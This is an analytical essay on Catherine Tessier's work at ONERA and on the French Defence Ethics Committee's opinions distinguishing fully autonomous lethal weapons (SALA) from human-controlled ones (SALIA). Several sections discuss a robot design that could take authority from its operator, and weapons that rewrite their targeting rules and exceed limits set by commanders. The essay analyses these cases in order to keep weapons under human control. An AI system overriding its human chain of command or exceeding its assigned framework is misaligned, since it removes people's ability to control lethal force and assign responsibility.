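ONERA created the post of research integrity and research ethics officer in 2018, the year its chief executive signed the French charter of ethics for research professions. Tessier holds the post, which combines two rather different jobs.

ONERA says its research integrity officer trains staff to recognise fraud and less blatant "questionable research practices", such as splitting one set of results into as many papers as possible. Her training also covers the pressures that lead people into such conduct. When somebody alleges a breach, she investigates it under national procedures, sometimes with her counterparts at other institutions. ONERA does not say how many allegations she has dealt with. In 2023 ONERA adopted an internal charter on who counts as an author. According to the Toulouse slides, an author must contribute to the science, help to write and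 revise the text, approve the final version and answer for all of it.

Research ethics concerns whether and how to do a piece of research. Tessier advises colleagues who have to submit a study to an ethics committee or complete the ethics self-assessment for a European grant. Since 2023, ONERA has held informal "ethics workshops" to get staff used to ethical thinking. According to ONERA, its artificial intelligence laboratory, AILab, has made Tessier its contact for ethics and AI.

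She has taught engineers as well. CNRS News describes her as a professor at ISAE-SUPAERO but does not say what she taught there.

### Two talks on text-generating AI

On 6 June 2025, Tessier spoke about AI and research integrity at the congress of the SAES, the French society of university English scholars. The programme, SAES's *Transitions induites par l'Intelligence Artificielle dans la recherche en anglistique* (2025), introduces her as an integrity officer who studies AI in that role. Her slides, *Usages en recherche de logiciels (dits d'« intelligence artificielle ») de production de texte* (Tessier, 2025), begin by defining artificial intelligence as a scientific discipline and a chatbot as a piece of software. They describe typing a request as programming the software, which then produces, for example, the most likely sequence of words to follow. The software relies on statistical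 correlations from a huge body of text, along with filtering and human annotation.

She derives several problems from this description. The software does not "understand", so the dialogue is an illusion. It has no notion of "truth" and can produce errors. Researchers may not be able to reproduce its results. Users of an open online tool disclose whatever they type into it, and the output may draw on other people's original work.

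French guidance on research integrity covers similar topics but is more encouraging about using generative AI. Chatila (2025) lists tasks for which Ofis, the national research integrity office, considers it usable, including developing hypotheses, writing code and summarising articles, provided that people remain in control and are open about using it.

Parlier and Lafont report that Tessier turned from research to society in the March 2026 lecture, saying that fluent but wrong answers create an illusion of understanding, especially for non-experts, while experts can benefit if they check the output. She said homework loses its point if a pupil can hand it to a machine, because people learn through effort, error and working things out for themselves. She also warned that automation could erode expertise and reduce the need for beginners at work, and that answers based on statistical averages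 could make people's writing and thinking more alike. She also discussed "deadbots", chatbots that imitate dead people using the digital traces they left.

### Which of her objections depend on weak models?

Tessier's description of how chatbots work, which she calls "very schematic" in her slides, is accurate for a sketch. A language model does calculate probabilities for the next piece of text, but we can infer little from this about what the model can do. Developers now also train models by rewarding answers that pass a test, such as code that runs correctly, so a model's most likely answer need not be the most common one in the original texts. By late 2026, models were still statistical systems, but they could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical theorems that no human had managed to prove.

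Her remark about truth also needs qualifying, because it was stronger for the English scholars she was addressing than it would have been for mathematicians. When a model writes a proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step, so the proof can be verified whether or not the model has any notion of truth. No such program exists for an interpretation of a novel.

Her warning about errors becomes somewhat weaker as models improve, but it still applies because rarer mistakes are harder to catch when people stop looking for them. In Tessier's own simulator trials, most pilots missed the autopilot's unwanted climb, and an expert checking a system that is nearly always right is in a similar position. The worry about uniform writing also depends partly on how the models work, since developers can train them to give more varied answers and users can ask for them.

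Other objections would apply even to a perfect model. Typing a confidential document into an outside service discloses it to that service. A better model also wouldn't resolve concerns about the rights of authors whose work is in the training data. If a scholar uses a chatbot to classify a thousand letters, others can't reproduce the work once the company has changed or withdrawn the model. If a model produces a formal proof, however, anyone can check it without running the model again.

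The arguments about learning and skill get stronger as models improve, because pupils are more likely to hand their essays to a good chatbot, and employers will replace beginners only with software that does the work well. But these are predictions, and the report of the lecture gives no data for them. The size of the effects also depends on how people use the tools. A pupil who asks for an explanation and then solves the problem still makes the effort that Tessier cares about. Her remedy is for people to think critically about why they use these tools and whether they need to. That may help the pupil, but it does little for a graduate whose first job no longer exists, because employers decide whether to keep such jobs.

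Deadbots raise both kinds of objection. Tessier argues that they show the limits of reproducing a person digitally. A better imitation would weaken that argument, but her questions about consent, dignity and grief would remain. She also mentioned systems that write a person's "advance directives" (their stated wishes about medical care) after they have died. Even if such a system guessed every wish correctly, the person would not have agreed to let it write on their behalf.

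## The Defence Ethics Committee and autonomy in weapons

The Defence Ethics Committee advises the French armed forces minister, and Tessier has been a member since its creation in 2020. By then she had been writing about armed robots for eight years, starting with the project on shared authority that she ran with Florian Gros and Thierry Pichevin.

### A robot that could overrule its operator

In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* (2012), Gros, Tessier and Pichevin argued that robots have autonomy of means but not of ends. A robot can work out how to reach a goal, but people set the goal. The three doubted that a robot with its own goals would be useful on a battlefield, because control over a robot's goals is one of the main reasons for using robots there.

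They then asked who is responsible for harm when a person and a robot share control. When the operator has authority, the robot is a tool and the operator is responsible for any harm it causes. They were less sure about who is responsible when the robot has authority, and suggested a kind of contract under which the operator and robot would both follow rules drawn from the laws of war and monitor each other. Either would lose authority by breaking the rules. If one aimed at a civilian and the other did nothing, both would be equally responsible. A court would judge the operator, and engineers would replace the faulty part of the robot's program.

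To test this, the team built two simulated battlefield scenarios in which people throw rocks at the robot or its allies, or plant explosives. The experimenters would push the operator towards an immoral response, and the robot would have to detect this and take over. The software could not yet observe the operator, so the team was writing evaluations of possible actions in advance.

The contract works the same way in both directions, which seems to me a mistake, because a robot that can only block a shot is much easier to justify than one that can take over the firing. Even blocking is risky, since a false alarm could leave a soldier under attack unable to fire.

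Tessier (2017) later raised these issues as questions in *Robots et éthique*, slides for a Toulouse workshop. She asked by what criteria a robot might take control from a person, and whether anyone could predict what the two would do together. She also asked whether an armed robot should attack a target in the middle of a crowd, and answered that there is no optimal decision, only arguments for and against each option. The ONERA drone dilemma has the same premise. The slides mention "meaningful human control", a phrase she credits to the IEEE, an international engineers' association. In *Design and uses of robots*, Tessier says that she is raising ethical questions and offers no judgement on what people should do in robotics.

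### What a weapon would have to recognise

Tessier wrote about the technical side of autonomy for a 2015 French book on whether to ban drones and killer robots, and published an updated English version in 2017. In her view, a good handover of control between a person and a robot should offset the weaknesses of both. She made her most detailed argument about weapons in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), written with Ganascia and Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware. They thought it more useful to ask which functions of a weapon people have handed to software than whether the weapon is autonomous.

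Software has long steered weapons without much controversy, but using it to identify targets is more sensitive. Existing weapons compare radar signals or images with a database of signatures, which works for large objects such as tanks, airbases and missile batteries. The software cannot assess what is around these objects, so it may correctly identify a missile battery but miss the civilians next to it. For this reason, people supervise the targeting before or during the mission.

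An autonomous weapon would change how people designate a target. A soldier aims at a particular thing, whereas the users of an autonomous weapon would write a rule in advance, and whatever fitted the rule would become a target. For this to work in a complex setting, the weapon would need to do three things:

1. Use a mathematical description of the possible situations, the relevant objects and the available actions, although no situation is standard.
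2. Recognise those situations and objects from sensor data.
3. Assess whether an action respects the principles of humanity, discrimination between military targets and civilians, and proportionality.

Much of the human judgement therefore moves from the operator to the people who write the descriptions and choose which information counts. Ganascia and colleagues asked who those people would be, how they would prove that the software obeyed the law, and whom a court should prosecute if it didn't.

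They also argued that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, nobody can train a machine to do so from the same photographs. This is too strong, because developers can label old photographs using facts that came out later, and a weapon may have other sensors. Machine recognition has also improved greatly since 2018. But better recognition does not settle the third task, which is to judge how much harm to civilians a military gain can justify.

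### The argument with the ban campaign

The 2018 article replied to a 2015 open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 3,700 researchers and 20,000 other people had signed the letter. Ganascia and colleagues said they shared the signatories' unease but found the science weak. They disliked the term "killer robot", which suggests a machine that intends to kill, and pointed out that nobody speaks of a "killer missile".

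Some of their objections are good. The letter defined autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. The US military definition it drew on specifies that they do this once activated, and includes weapons that a supervisor can override. The letter also used "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" interchangeably, although an autopilot may involve no AI.

Other arguments against the letter are weaker. The letter predicted both an arms race between major powers and weapons as common as Kalashnikovs. Ganascia and colleagues found this combination implausible because only rich states could afford the research, as with nuclear weapons. But software costs little to copy, and they conceded that civilian technology companies were already ahead of the arms industry. They also said that the US Defense Department had adopted a ten-year moratorium on autonomous and semi-autonomous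 weapons in 2012, but a passage they quote from the 2012 directive permits some autonomous weapons for non-lethal attacks on equipment.

They rejected the letter's comparison with gunpowder and nuclear weapons because autonomy adds distance between soldier and target, not firepower. *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022) makes the same comparison, but in terms of how each invention shaped conflict, which an invention can do without adding firepower.

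The larger problem is that their technical case is mostly about weapons that obey the law. They thought the difficulty of formalising the law and assigning responsibility would delay autonomous weapons, "perhaps indefinitely", but it would not delay somebody willing to build a weapon that chose its targets badly. Ganascia and colleagues came close to this point when they observed that people who fight dirty wars may not care about precision.

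### The committee's members

The minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons on 10 January 2020. Bernard Pêcheur, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has chaired the committee from the start. According to the Ministère des Armées, it had 18 members in 2025. Eight held military rank, and three of them had left active service. The vice-chair, General Bernard Thorette, is a former head of the army, and Colonel Bruno Paupy had commanded a drone squadron. The civilians included a neurologist, a historian and a former bank chairman.

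Eleven of the 18, including Tessier, had served since 2020. The other ten included a management professor and two staff members of the armaments directorate, which buys the forces' weapons. None of the ten is listed as a researcher in computing or robotics.

### SALA and SALIA

The committee answered on 29 April 2021 in *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*. It divided the more advanced weapons into two kinds, whose French abbreviations differ by one letter.

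A SALA is a fully autonomous lethal weapon system. Its makers have programmed it to be able to change its own operating rules, especially for engaging targets, beyond the framework that people set. It can then calculate a decision to act without the military command assessing the situation.

A SALIA is a lethal weapon system that includes some autonomous functions but stays under human control. After assessing the situation, the command may assign it critical tasks, including identifying and engaging targets, within a limited area and time. The system must have safeguards that prevent the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and report on what happened.

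Applied to particular systems, the committee's scheme gives these results:

| System | Category |
| --- | --- |
| Sea mine that detects a warship | Automated weapon, neither SALA nor SALIA |
| Drone that a crew flies remotely | Outside the opinion |
| Software that helps an officer choose a target | Decision aid, outside the opinion |
| Weapon that finds and attacks targets inside limits set by the command, with safeguards | SALIA |
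| Weapon that can rewrite its targeting rules and exceed its limits | SALA |

The fourth row matters most because a weapon in it could meet another definition of a SALA. In a 2020 parliamentary report, the deputies Gouttefarde and de Ganay defined a SALA as a weapon that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. France can therefore renounce SALA in the committee's sense and still use weapons that many people would call autonomous.

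### Why refuse one and accept the other?

The committee agreed with the government's earlier decision to renounce the use of SALA, for four reasons. SALA would break the chain of command. They would conflict with a constitutional principle that the state's authorities must be free to decide how to use the armed forces. They would offer no assurance of complying with the laws of war. They would also go against French military ethics, which the committee summed up as honour, dignity, control of force and humanity.

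The first ground follows almost directly from the definition, since a SALA acts without the command's assessment. The third could weaken as machines improve. The fourth, which concerns dignity, does not depend on technology, but the committee discusses mainly the dignity of French soldiers and warns of an identity crisis in the forces. Ganascia and colleagues had asked whether it is acceptable at all to let a machine decide to kill a human being, which gives more weight to the person killed.

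The committee accepted SALIA because it expected them to react faster, strike more precisely and keep soldiers out of danger. Its examples include defence against missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound and against swarms of small armed drones. In return, it wanted trained users, legal review throughout a weapon's life, tested critical functions and a clear record of who is responsible for what. Four of its rules concern control during a mission:

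- The command gives every mission an objective, limits in space and time, and rules of engagement.
- Only the chain of command may change the objectives of a mission in progress, or cancel it.
- However urgent the situation, the command must explicitly approve any new framework.
- No SALIA may give another SALIA a mission that goes beyond the original framework without the command's approval.

The robot that Gros, Tessier and Pichevin imagined in 2012 would fit badly with the second rule, because it could stop an operator from attacking, and so perhaps end a mission, without approval from anyone higher up.

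### Can the line hold?

The committee itself raised the main objection, which is that a weapon that exceeded its limits might occasionally bring a military advantage, and a commander might then accept it. Fast attacks make this more likely, because a weapon that meets something outside its framework has to wait for approval when delay is most dangerous. The committee concluded that the line must rest on technical or organisational safeguards, such as certification or a design that prevents the weapon from exceeding its limits, as well as on people using the weapon well.

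This works well against the tempted commander, who cannot order a weapon to do what its design rules out, but less well against a commander who sets very wide limits at the start. The definition of a SALIA requires a limited area and time but sets no maximum for either, so a weapon given a whole region and several weeks might never need to exceed its framework.

Machine learning makes the distinction harder to draw. A weapon that learns during a mission may change how it selects targets, and somebody has to decide whether it has changed its rules or only become better at applying them. The committee recommended that the ministry define the conditions for such learning, but did not forbid it.

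Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a death resulted from a human decision or a machine's calculation. La Grande Conversation's *Tuer sans décider* (2026) discusses an episode in Libya in which an autonomous weapon may have killed people. The difference lay in a few lines of code, and nobody could establish afterwards which it had been. The committee wanted investigators to be able to inspect a SALIA after an incident. This would help a French inquiry with access to the software, but a foreign government would have to rely on France's account. The distinction is therefore better suited to regulating one country's forces than to supporting a treaty.

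### The later opinion and French policy

The committee returned to the subject after the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* contains nine principles and twelve recommendations covering military AI in general, including medicine. The two duties that define a SALIA reappear as general principles. Human decisions must remain subject to the command's assessment of the situation, and whoever makes them must report to a higher authority. The committee also repeated its calls for legal review, clear chains of responsibility and ethical reflection alongside research.

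The newer recommendations focus more on the people who use the systems. The committee wants ergonomic studies under real operating conditions, and training that helps soldiers notice when an AI function has degraded and take back control. It also wants soldiers to keep practising the skills they would need without AI. The committee has added programmers and the workers who label training data to the people whose responsibilities should be defined.

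The committee says that the acceptable degree of automation depends on circumstances, and recommends that commanders and their delegates be able to vary it for some functions. This could loosen human control in practice. Tessier and Dehais had criticised this kind of adjustable autonomy for trusting the operator too much. The training in spotting faults partly addresses their criticism, if soldiers have time to use it.

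French policy has likewise combined a refusal of SALA with wider military use of AI. The minister, Florence Parly, renounced SALA in a speech on 5 April 2019, promising that "Terminator" would not march in the 14 July parade. The ministry began its defence AI strategy the same year, expanded it in January 2024 to speed up the use of AI across the forces, and created a dedicated agency, AMIAD, that May. The refusal covers only the most autonomous systems, so how much control people keep in practice depends largely on how strictly the ministry applies the conditions for the others.

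### What Tessier may have contributed

The committee presents the definitions of SALA and SALIA as its own, without crediting any member, but some passages in its text are close to Tessier's earlier work. Ganascia and colleagues defined autonomy as a machine's ability to function independently of another agent, with "non-trivial behaviors" in complex and changing environments. The committee's account of autonomy in robotics has the same elements in nearly the same order. Both texts also give the difficulty of judging an armed child as an example of the limits of programming.

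This may reflect Tessier's influence, but the definition came from CERNA's recommendations on robotics, which she wrote with five other people and which any committee member could have read. Like Tessier, the committee also promised to avoid describing machines in human terms, but it did not entirely succeed. The body of the 2021 opinion refers to a weapon "calculating" lethal decisions, while the summary refers to it taking "lethal initiatives".

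### Independence

Tessier works for a research centre that the armed forces ministry supervises, and she also advises the minister on what the ministry should do. This is not unusual on the committee, which includes serving officers and armaments staff. The ministry's list of members describes their careers but does not include declarations of interest.

The most obvious conflict of interest concerns research. The committee called it legitimate and indispensable to continue research on autonomy in lethal weapons, partly so that France can counter other countries' SALA. ONERA relies heavily on contracts and could benefit from such work, so readers have more reason to seek a second opinion on this recommendation than on the refusal of SALA. The conflict doesn't make the advice wrong, and a committee without anyone from defence research would have known less about how autonomous machines fail.

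The government had renounced only the use of SALA. The committee went further and said that France should not manufacture or export them either. Cathy Thilly-Soussan, who had served on the committee since 2020, was by 2025 an adviser in the armaments directorate's international department.
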